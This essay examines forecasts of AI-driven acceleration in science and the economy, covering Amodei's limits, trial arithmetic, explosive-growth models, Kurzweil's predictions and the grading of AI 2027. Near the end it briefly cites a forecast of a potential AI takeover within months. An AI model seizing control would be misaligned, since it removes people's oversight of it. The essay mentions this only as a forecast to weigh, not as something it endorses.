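*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends that AI systems choose what to test by weighing how plausible an idea is, what the test costs and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes and ranks hypotheses, already does some of this. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) reports that the doctoral student Anna Pertl asked it for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, proposed 108 strategies and rejected 107 of them. The remaining strategy was to glue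 together the protein clusters that switch on the MYC gene. A company co-founded by the head of Pertl's laboratory was instead trying to dissolve those clusters.

Pertl and a colleague first had to spend almost an hour correcting Co-Scientist, because it had mistaken the clusters for the drug, when they were the target. Weeks later, Pertl repeated the request, but limited it to hypotheses she could test within the time and budget of a doctorate. Co-Scientist could easily generate and rank ideas, but it found no viable hypothesis within those limits.

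Simulation can make some experiments unnecessary. Kelly is right that researchers must check a simulation against real cells, but they don't have to repeat the whole check for every question. Once they trust a simulation of how the liver breaks down drugs, they can use it on thousands of candidates, so most of the slow work comes at the start. The simulation may still be wrong about a new kind of drug that behaves in ways nobody checked.

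### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former biologist, tried to work out how much of this delay would remain in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrowed the economists' idea of marginal returns, meaning what one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory short of data may likewise gain little from more intelligence. He listed five things that could run short or get in the way.

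| Limit | Amodei's example | What might ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the physical world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | Laboratory methods that replace animal experiments |
| Missing data | Physicists have too few accelerator results to choose between theories | A bigger accelerator |
| Inherent complexity | Three bodies moving under gravity can be chaotic | Very little |
| Human constraints | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Better-run trials, or places with simpler rules |
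| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Inherent complexity is the least obvious of these limits. If errors in a forecast of a chaotic system grow tenfold every five days, starting with measurements a thousand times more precise extends the useful forecast by only 15 days. A superintelligence would need measurements a thousand times more precise again to gain another 15 days.

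Amodei expects these limits to be severe at first and to loosen as AI finds ways round them. He predicts that once AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

His main reason is that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He guesses that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or changing living things, and that these account for more than half of all progress. He thinks a shortage of intelligence limits how often they happen. The same few people often make several, which suggests skill more than luck, and many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see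 that they could use it to edit genes.

The CRISPR example is good evidence that important ideas can go unnoticed, but weaker evidence that better thinkers would have found this one sooner. Amodei chose it knowing how it turned out, and the 1980s literature also contained many odd findings about bacteria that led nowhere. Scientists who make one big discovery also get more money and better students, which could help explain why they make another. Finding the idea was also only part of the delay, since regulators first approved a CRISPR treatment in late 2023, about 11 years after researchers showed that the method could cut chosen stretches of DNA.

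Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though both require progress at least 100 times as fast as usual. This is because he expects an unavoidable delay while people build equipment and run the first experiments, with many projects proceeding in parallel. If nothing useful arrived for two years and progress then ran at 125 times its normal speed, the first ten years would bring 1,000 years' worth of progress, but the first year would bring none.

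In a January 2026 essay he extended the prediction from biology to scientific and economic progress in general, according to Techno-Science's *What if AI made researchers and engineers more indispensable than ever?*. The broader prediction needs more support than he gave for biology, because his argument about a few decisive tools comes from that field. Techno-Science points out that a material with remarkable properties in the laboratory still has to be cheap, durable, safe and possible to make in quantity, which often takes years to work out.

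A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* made the opposite complaint, that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair point about certainty, but someone who expects a particular bottleneck to disappear by a particular date needs at least a rough idea of how that would happen.

### How long a new drug would take

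On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, its AI-discovered drug for lung scarring. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest stage of testing before approval. According to the company's announcement, this is the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

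The table below uses three and a half years for this last stage and an assumed five years for discovery and laboratory work. It leaves out the smaller trials before Phase 3. For a faster last stage, it uses two figures from Amodei, the nine months regulators took to approve the messenger-RNA vaccines against COVID and the roughly two months he thinks they could have taken.

| Case | Discovery | Last stage | Total | Overall speed-up |
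|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 years | 3.5 years | 8.5 years | none |
| Discovery 10 times faster | 6 months | 3.5 years | 4 years | 2.1 times |
| Discovery instant | none | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 2.4 times |
| Discovery 10 times faster, nine-month approval | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months | 6.8 times |
| Discovery 10 times faster, two-month approval | 6 months | 2 months | 8 months | 13 times |

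Once discovery is ten times faster, making it instant saves only another six months, while cutting the last stage to nine months saves almost three years. Counting the earlier trials would further reduce the effect of faster discovery.

Amodei's answer is that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statistics supports him on this. If d is a drug's average benefit divided by the usual spread between patients, a trial that compares two groups needs roughly

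16/d² patients in each group

to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. A weak drug with d at 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while one five times as effective needs only 16. Better drugs would therefore mean much smaller trials.

Safety trials would still need many patients. To be 95% confident that a serious side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, doctors need to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case, however well the drug works. The length of a trial can also depend more on how fast a disease spreads or progresses than on the number of patients. The vaccine trials finished quickly partly because the virus was spreading fast, so enough unvaccinated volunteers soon fell ill. Lung scarring usually gets worse over months and years, so nobody can tell whether a drug has slowed it without waiting.

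Many drugs fail, so testing candidates in parallel saves a lot of time. Suppose one candidate in ten works and each test takes three and a half years. Testing candidates one after another would take 35 years on average to find one that works. With enough money and patients, testing 22 at once would give a 90% chance of at least one success after three and a half years. If better design raised the success rate to one in two, four candidates would be enough for the same chance.

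Parallel testing helps less when each drug builds on what doctors learned from the last one. At 8.5 years per round, almost 12 rounds fit in a century. A decade fits two and a half rounds at four years each, or eight at 15 months each. Amodei's prediction is therefore plausible for diseases that need only what he calls "a few tries", provided that both discovery and trials become much faster.

### Fields where answers are quick to check

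Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI's effect on a field depends heavily on how long it takes to check an answer.

| Field | Recent result | How people check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AI proved the Riemann hypothesis | Proof-checking software | About a day |
| Software | Coding activity rose by up to 180%, releases by 30% | Tests, review and use | Minutes to months |
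| Laboratory biology | Scientists report more untested hypotheses | Experiments on cells and animals | Days to months |
| Medicine | Rentosertib entered Phase 3 | Trials in patients | Three to four years for the last stage |

The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open for 167 years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026 after about six weeks of work with the company's model Claude, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Specialists confirmed it the next day with several independent checking programs. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts it among hundreds of long-standing problems solved with AI since September.

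Theoretical computer science has the same advantage. Earlier in November, a research system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Lean also verified that proof, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that human experts had gone through and understood it.

Understanding a proof can take longer than checking it. Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in the Riemann proof, and mathematicians are looking for shorter explanations. The proof also does not lead straight to a new technology. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so the proof's immediate practical value is probably small. The methods behind the proof may matter more.

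People disagree about how far AI's ability to find such proofs extends. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI suggests that the methods may not work far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Even if Yudkowsky is right, some definite tests are slow. A Phase 3 trial gives a fairly definite answer, but an AI that learned from such trials would get each result only after several years.

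Software can be tested quickly, but turning it into something people use takes longer. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, and downloads did not rise to match. These figures fit the usual bottleneck formula if coding is a little over a third of the work and nothing else has become faster. This estimate is rough, because more activity isn't the same as faster work and 180% was the largest effect they found.

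In the natural sciences, AI has so far helped most with desk work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. In their survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field.

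*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. That is about 15% of a 45-hour week, which is valuable but far from a tenfold speed-up. They put most of the saved time into more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI might not yet do well still constrained discovery.

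A growing backlog is to be expected if ideas become easier to produce but experiments don't become easier to run. Science could still be speeding up, because a scientist with 50 ideas can test the best five instead of the only five they have. That requires a good way of ranking ideas, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls how to check AI-generated ideas the biggest question facing science funders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the clearest breakthroughs come in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science. This agrees with Amodei's claim that intelligence can't fully make up for missing data.

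Anthropic's economists reached a similar result in *How scientists use Claude* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions. They estimated that current AI could roughly double output in computational fields, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026). Their highest estimate was 16 times, and laboratory work limited the gains in biology and chemistry. If the rest of the work stayed as slow as before, a 16-fold gain would require AI to eliminate about 94% of the time research now takes.

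AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* goes further and argues that AI could make science worse. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed. If the bottleneck is absorbing and correcting results, producing more papers adds to the backlog without speeding up progress. This argument is useful for fields in which papers are hard to check, but it fits computer-checked mathematics poorly because software has removed most of the queue for verification there.

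### Explosive growth in the whole economy

Technology could advance quickly in a few fields without making the whole economy grow much faster. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments about whether AI could produce "explosive growth", defined as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous record. That is roughly ten times the growth rate of today's richest economies.

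The best argument in favour is the feedback loop that Davidson described, in which extra output pays for more AI workers and more research. In the model they use, growth accelerates whenever

r + d > 1

Here r measures the returns to research, and d measures how much output rises when the economy doubles everything it can build more of. An estimate for the United States puts r at about 0.32, so d has to be above 0.68. Doubling all the machines, buildings and AI workers would then need to raise output by only about 60%. The shortages that worry sceptics would lower d, because doubling these inputs adds less output if land, energy or minerals cannot grow with them.

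Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth could happen without any new inventions if AI workers were cheap enough. They estimated that hardware and electricity for a machine with the computing power of a human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow 30% a year. But if a brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, the economy would have to invest its entire output. The $15,000 leaves out robot bodies, and they put some industrial robots at about $100,000 each.

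Their remaining argument is that slow automation could prevent explosive growth without making the world any less rich in the end. Under the formula that Tadepalli applied to AI research, automating 90% of tasks could cause a one-off 100-fold rise in output if tasks can partly replace one another. At 30% growth a year, that rise would take between 17 and 18 years. If it takes 40 years, growth averages only about 12% a year.

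Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | 10–33% |
| Automation is slow | 10–33% |
| People can't get AI to do reliably what they want | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
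| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physical laws set a limit | 1–10% |

If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be between about 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century somewhat higher, at 33% to 66%, provided that AI can do nearly all the work people do. They argue that the objections tend to be right or wrong together. For example, if great intelligence helps get round one shortage, it probably helps get round others. This is reasonable, but it makes the answer depend on how useful superhuman intelligence is, which they list as an open question.

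They are least convincing on slow automation. They think the change from the first large economic effects to full automation could take at most about 30 to 40 years, but a 100-fold rise over that time averages well below 30% a year. They reply that most of the growth would come at the end, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. That works only if people eventually automate nearly everything, and they concede that the need for general-purpose robots could cause a long delay.

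On shortages, they note that buildings and roads cover only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. That area could grow more than 60-fold, but only by covering every farm and forest. More output doesn't always take more space, which is a better reason to doubt that land would stop growth early. Equipment is a more immediate problem. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with occasional years near 15%. Explosive growth would need factories, power stations and mines to expand twice as fast as in the best of those years.

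Many economists put more weight on Baumol effects. When some goods become very cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever is still expensive, such as personal care, and progress in those areas then determines growth in the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu accept the mechanism but think it is too weak to prevent explosive growth. They calculate that output could still rise eightfold even if people insisted on human work for a quarter of all tasks and other goods were poor substitutes for it. That would allow about eight years of growth at 30% a year.

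The economist Daron Acemoglu left changes in how science is done out of his forecast because he didn't expect large ones within ten years. AI has since transformed parts of mathematics, but a proof adds little to economic output until someone finds a use for it, so Acemoglu may still be right about growth.

Anthropic's own economic scenarios, described in Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, also stay below the 30% threshold. In the most extreme one, AI improves itself repeatedly and takes over nearly all knowledge work, but physical work, such as hands-on nursing, still needs people. The US economy grows by 15% a year and reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030, compared with $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario. Anthropic does not present these scenarios as predictions, but they suggest that even very fast progress in thinking might not be enough to reach 30% without robots.

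### Limits that delay and limits that rule out

Physical law prevents any intelligence from sending a message faster than light or forecasting a chaotic system indefinitely. But most useful technologies are far from such limits. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that known physics would allow enough computing on Earth to run 10¹⁷ virtual workers, more than ten million for every person alive. Nobody yet knows whether the obstacles to Drexler's rigid nanofactories can be overcome with time or whether the machines could never work well enough to be useful.

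Laws and customs can delay a technology indefinitely. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that work but that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. Erdil and Besiroglu give a counterexample from England, which from the 1780s banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted the export of machines. People smuggled both out, and by the 1840s the government had given up. The difference may be that other countries had much to gain from copying England's machines, while few people thought they needed supersonic flight. Countries competing over AI would probably behave more like England's rivals.

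Treatments for ageing, which Kelly and Amodei discuss, may face the longest delay of any medicine. The direct way to test whether a drug makes people live longer is to give it to them and wait decades. Three such trials in a row would take most of a century, even if a superintelligence designed each drug in an afternoon. Amodei therefore thinks the most important step may be to find reliable biomarkers, signs in the body that show how fast someone is ageing. Researchers would still have to confirm that the biomarkers predict lifespan, but they could do part of that without waiting, by studying stored blood from people who have already died.

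## How singularity forecasts are made and how they have fared

Most people who give a date for the singularity get it by extending a trend, usually in the cost of computing, and few allow for the time that experiments and clinical trials take. Some of the dates have already passed. Early forecasters were often far too optimistic about AI, but people who expected slow progress have also made large errors, especially since 2022.

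### The law of accelerating returns

The best-known theory behind such dates is from Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that progress with any one method follows an S-curve, levelling off as the method's potential runs out. A new method then takes over, and the succession of S-curves keeps overall progress exponential. In computing he counted five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to end by 2019, and thought three-dimensional circuits would come next.

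A series of S-curves stays exponential only if each new method arrives on time and improves performance by about the same factor as the last. If each method improves performance 1,000-fold over 20 years, performance rises about 41% a year. If the next method takes 40 years to do the same, the rise drops to about 19% a year. New methods did arrive in time in computing, but that doesn't show that another must, and the shape of one S-curve can't be used to predict when the next will start.

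Kurzweil's evidence on computing was a measured trend. He took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and worked out how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He fitted this formula:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

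He used this double exponential to forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain around 2023. He estimated that power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

Computing has kept getting cheaper, but apparently not at an accelerating rate. For 2026 the formula gives a 2.2-fold improvement a year, while Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate 1.5-fold. At 1.5-fold a year from 2001, $1,000 would have bought about 7,500 times as much computing by 2023, whereas the formula gives 2.4 million times as much. The gap is smaller for the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use, which Kurzweil expected to be at least 100 times cheaper.

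There is much less evidence for the claim about technology in general. Kurzweil also had figures for memory, DNA sequencing, communications and the number of computers on the internet. These are mostly information technologies, but he extended the law to every technology and to biological evolution. He estimated that the overall rate of progress had doubled in the previous decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Doubling every decade gives about 14,800 years, and he got the higher figure by assuming that the doubling would also speed up. There is no unit for measuring "progress" across medicine, transport and computing, so no later measurement could confirm either estimate.

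The philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that technology as a whole is accelerating. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compared his life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and most vaccines arrive, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought the inventions of his lifetime had changed much less. A reader replied with a list of dozens of inventions since about 1957, from pacemakers to satellite navigation. Both lists depend on what the compiler thinks worth including, but the fall in child mortality is a measurement, and rich countries can't repeat it because so few children there now die.

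### The complexity brake

Kurzweil explained the trend in computing with a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount people spend on computing. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and new knowledge comes in proportion to all the computing in use, so

dW/dt = kNW

where k is a constant. If N stays the same, W grows exponentially. If N also grows exponentially, W follows a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay is a slightly different curve, whose growth rate rises in a straight line, but the equation does give a double exponential.) The model assumes that each discovery leaves the next one no harder to make.

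Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked that assumption in a 2011 article for Technology Review. Arnold Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their argument that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake and thought it would apply strongly to the brain, where evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job.

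Suppose the brake changes the equation to

dW/dt = kN√W

If spending is constant, knowledge then grows only as the square of time. If spending grows exponentially, so does knowledge, but at a constant percentage rate. This second case would fit a computing trend that continues without accelerating, though slower growth in spending could also keep the trend from accelerating.

Allen and Greaves used the complexity brake to argue that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that faster hardware is not enough and that creating the software would require understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought that understanding the brain in such detail would require science to accelerate massively.

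Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book. He mainly argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves suggested, because its design has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome's design information compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of it for the brain. He also argued that software improves quickly, citing a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better algorithms made the solution 43,000 times faster, and faster processors multiplied that by 1,000.

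The genome argument is a good answer to the claim that every circuit needs its own explanation. But a short genome can still be very hard to understand, because it works only through the chemistry of a growing body. The software example covers one problem, and progress on it is weak evidence about software that thinks.

Since then developers have taken the third route, training large neural networks on text and other data without first understanding the brain in detail. Some of the resulting systems can prove long-standing conjectures. The complexity brake may well be slowing neuroscience, but it didn't stop AI, because developers can build a capable system without understanding how it works. Kurzweil was closer to right about the pace, although he had called copying the brain's design the most compelling route to the software. The main reason Allen and Greaves gave for their forecast about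 2045 has failed, but the forecast could still be right if the remaining human skills prove very hard to automate.

### Dated forecasts from Good to Kurzweil

| Forecast | Predicted date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not by 2000 | At least 25 years too early |
| Vinge, 1993: intelligence greater than human | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
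| Kurzweil, 2001: computers that read and understand documents on their own | By the 2010s | A few years early at most |
| Kurzweil, 2001: a brain's computing power for $1,000 | About 2023 | Probably too early |
| Kurzweil: AI that can do everything any person can | 2029 | Open |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011: no human-level AI | Before 2045 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the Singularity, with human intelligence multiplied a billion-fold | 2045 | Open |

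Good's forecast is the clearest failure. He defined the machine, set a deadline and put the chance above half, but no machine has met his definition yet. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range so wide that most of it could pass without giving much evidence for or against him. He also wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, by 2023. It is still unclear whether they did, because nobody can tell that people have the means until somebody succeeds.

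Kurzweil's 2029 forecast long seemed extreme but no longer does. AI has passed nearly everyone in mathematics and programming. But "everything any person can do" includes plumbing and nursing as well as screenwriting, and three years is very little time for robots to learn all of it. The 2045 forecast is harder to judge because nobody has defined a billion-fold increase in intelligence. If the increase began in 2029, intelligence would have to double 30 times in 16 years, or about once every six months.

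Sceptics have also been wrong. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and expected it to level off at about 72%, while warning that the figure was only notional. Use is now around 92% (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, many people thought in mid-2022 that real skill with language or in the visual arts would require artificial general intelligence. General-purpose models soon became very capable at both.

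The forecasts for 2025 are a better test than a count of misses from the whole history, because the same people predicted several quantities and could err in either direction. A count of misses would be unfair to the optimists, since they name dates much more often, and someone who says only that human-level AI is "a long way off" can't miss a deadline.

### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The writers never all agreed on them, and Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

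The group checked its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of fixing software faults, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue at the end-of-2025 rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

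The software test started from 72%, so the score rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which other forecasters made the same two errors. They expected 88% on the software test by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated the companies' combined revenue by about half.

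Across all its measures, the group put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the 21 months the scenario allowed from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, which moves the automation of coding to late 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029. The group averaged by category, partly because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the predictions one by one gives 75%. One of the larger shortfalls, in how much AI speeds up AI research, arose mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of that speedup for early 2025.

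In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. By then it had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the apparent improvement may come from leaving out a prediction that was far off. In the scenario, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this.

During 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding slipped to late 2029, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought it forward to mid-2028. A forecaster who follows the evidence should sometimes move a date later and sometimes earlier, but a shift of more than a year within a few months shows that any single date deserves little confidence.

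The disagreement had widened by late 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the group shortened its timelines again after METR published a report from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 is somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches the opposite conclusion from data published by OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected. Anthropic has released less data, so Naam uses little from it, and the two sides are partly describing different companies. Naam's measure is closer to real work than a benchmark is, but four months is a short period for judging a trend.

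### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates tended to fall around each forecaster's seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In his version, most hopeful predictions about future technology give about the latest date the forecaster could live to see.

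In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used 95 usable predictions from a collection of 257, estimated how long each forecaster could expect to live, and compared this with the predicted date for AI. The dates were widely scattered, with many falling well before or well after the forecaster's expected death.

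This is strong evidence against the strict version. It doesn't rule out a weaker bias towards dates within one's lifetime. That bias is hard to detect in a young forecaster with 50 years left, because almost any near date will fit. A better test would be whether older people predict earlier dates than younger people with the same information. A forecaster who badly wants to live to see the singularity could still have good reasons for the date.

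### Claims that the singularity is inevitable

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they disagree about history. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, from a looser group of sceptics. They say the two sides differ on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it. They think technical knowledge of today's AI doesn't settle any of these questions.

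Fisher and Severini most strongly criticize writers who call the change inevitable. Kurzweil treats the rise of intelligence as a pattern running from the Big Bang into the future, then uses that pattern to show what must come next. Past technologies may be a poor guide to AI, and predicting from them means assuming that the process behind them stays the same. Fisher and Severini find a subtler version of this problem in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which relied on surveys of experts instead of historical curves. The more recent survey had a response rate of 31%, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. The answers may therefore contain the same assumptions about history that Bostrom wanted to avoid.

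They also argue that believing such AI is inevitable can help to bring it about. If companies and governments think somebody is bound to build it, each has a reason to build it first. Vinge had already cited competition as a reason to expect the singularity. This is plausible, but belief and investment can only speed up a technology that is possible to build.

Fisher and Severini overstate what a moderate forecaster has to prove when they say that anyone who thinks human-level AI is near must show that technology will keep growing exponentially. AI could reach human level through a few more years of ordinary progress, even if all progress then slowed. Whether non-biological intelligence can be capable is also now largely an empirical question, because mathematicians can check an AI's proofs, whatever philosophers conclude about whether it understands them.

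### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objects to a common way of discussing speculative technology. A writer begins with "if this becomes possible", moves on to consequences that demand attention now, and ends up treating a merely possible event as something to expect. One of his examples is the argument that if people could abolish ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. Some writers conclude from this that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in deaths.

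Another forecast was based on measurements of brain implants. In 2002, patients with implants could send a computer 2 bits a minute, and in 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that at a similar rate of progress they would match natural speech by 2020. That date does not follow from the figures. If the rate had kept growing 20-fold every four years, patients would have reached the speed of speech by about 2013. If it had kept rising by the same number of bits each year, they would have sent only about 22 letters a minute in 2020.

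Nordmann also criticised Bostrom for arguing that assuming human-level AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Nordmann was right that uncertainty about two outcomes does not make them equally likely. But Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility that intelligent machines would exist by about 2050, which has turned out to be good advice. Nordmann thought ethical concern was scarce and that attention to such futures wasted it, and he grouped AI with immortality and molecular manufacturing. AI has since advanced a great deal, while the other two remain about as speculative as they were.

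Preparing for an event can be worthwhile even if the event is unlikely. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance and would cause 1,000 units of damage, and a precaution would halve that damage. The precaution saves 5 units on average, so it is worth buying for 1 unit. If the chance is 0.01%, it saves only 0.05 units on average and is no longer worth buying for 1 unit. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) discusses a stronger argument, that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high regardless of what more credible models predict. The arithmetic is correct, but someone still has to justify the 1% and show that the precaution would work in conditions nobody has seen.

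The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay recommends anticipating a technology's effects when progress is rapid, discoveries could reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can still influence them. AI meets these conditions much better than immortality does. The essay also suggests considering only plausible extensions of present systems and asking what hazards each would create, without predicting which will arrive. This answers most of Nordmann's objection, because the hazards are always treated as conditional on the systems arriving.

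### Predicting the unpredictable

Some writers call the singularity a limit on prediction and then describe what lies beyond it. Vinge wrote that our models must be discarded at that point, yet he expected a million years' worth of developments within a century. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil called the Singularity a "rupture in the fabric of human history" and forecast that in 2059, fourteen years after the date he later gave for the Singularity, one cent would buy the computing power of the whole human race.

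Kurzweil noticed the problem and said that he had found it difficult to see past the singularity when he wrote his first book in the 1980s, but had since decided that people could say meaningful things about what came after. Kurzweil (2006), *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to Kelly, compares the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole and says that seeing past it is difficult but not impossible. This removes the contradiction but gives up the claim that nobody can see past the singularity, which had made it different from any other period of fast change.

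Some predictions are reasonable even when the forecaster knows very little. A beginner can predict that a chess champion will beat them without predicting a single move. Similarly, people might reasonably expect a superintelligence to find better medicines and to stay within the speed of light. Predicting particular devices, such as nanobots in the bloodstream by 2030, is more like predicting the champion's moves. The more strongly a writer insists that superhuman minds will think of things we can't, the less reason we have to trust that writer's list of what those minds will build.

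### What a testable forecast has to specify

A testable forecast needs an observable event, a date, a probability and a result that would count against it. Good's forecast had nearly all of these, though checking "every intellectual activity" would take a long time. Mowshowitz describes a recent forecast by Paul Christiano of a "potential takeover" by AI within 6 to 12 months. It has an event and a date but no probability, so a year without a takeover would neither confirm nor refute it.

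One forecaster at the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, each about ten points below the group's model. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. That point is hard to observe because no company has to make the choice. The forecasts also apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, a missed date won't show whether the forecast was wrong.

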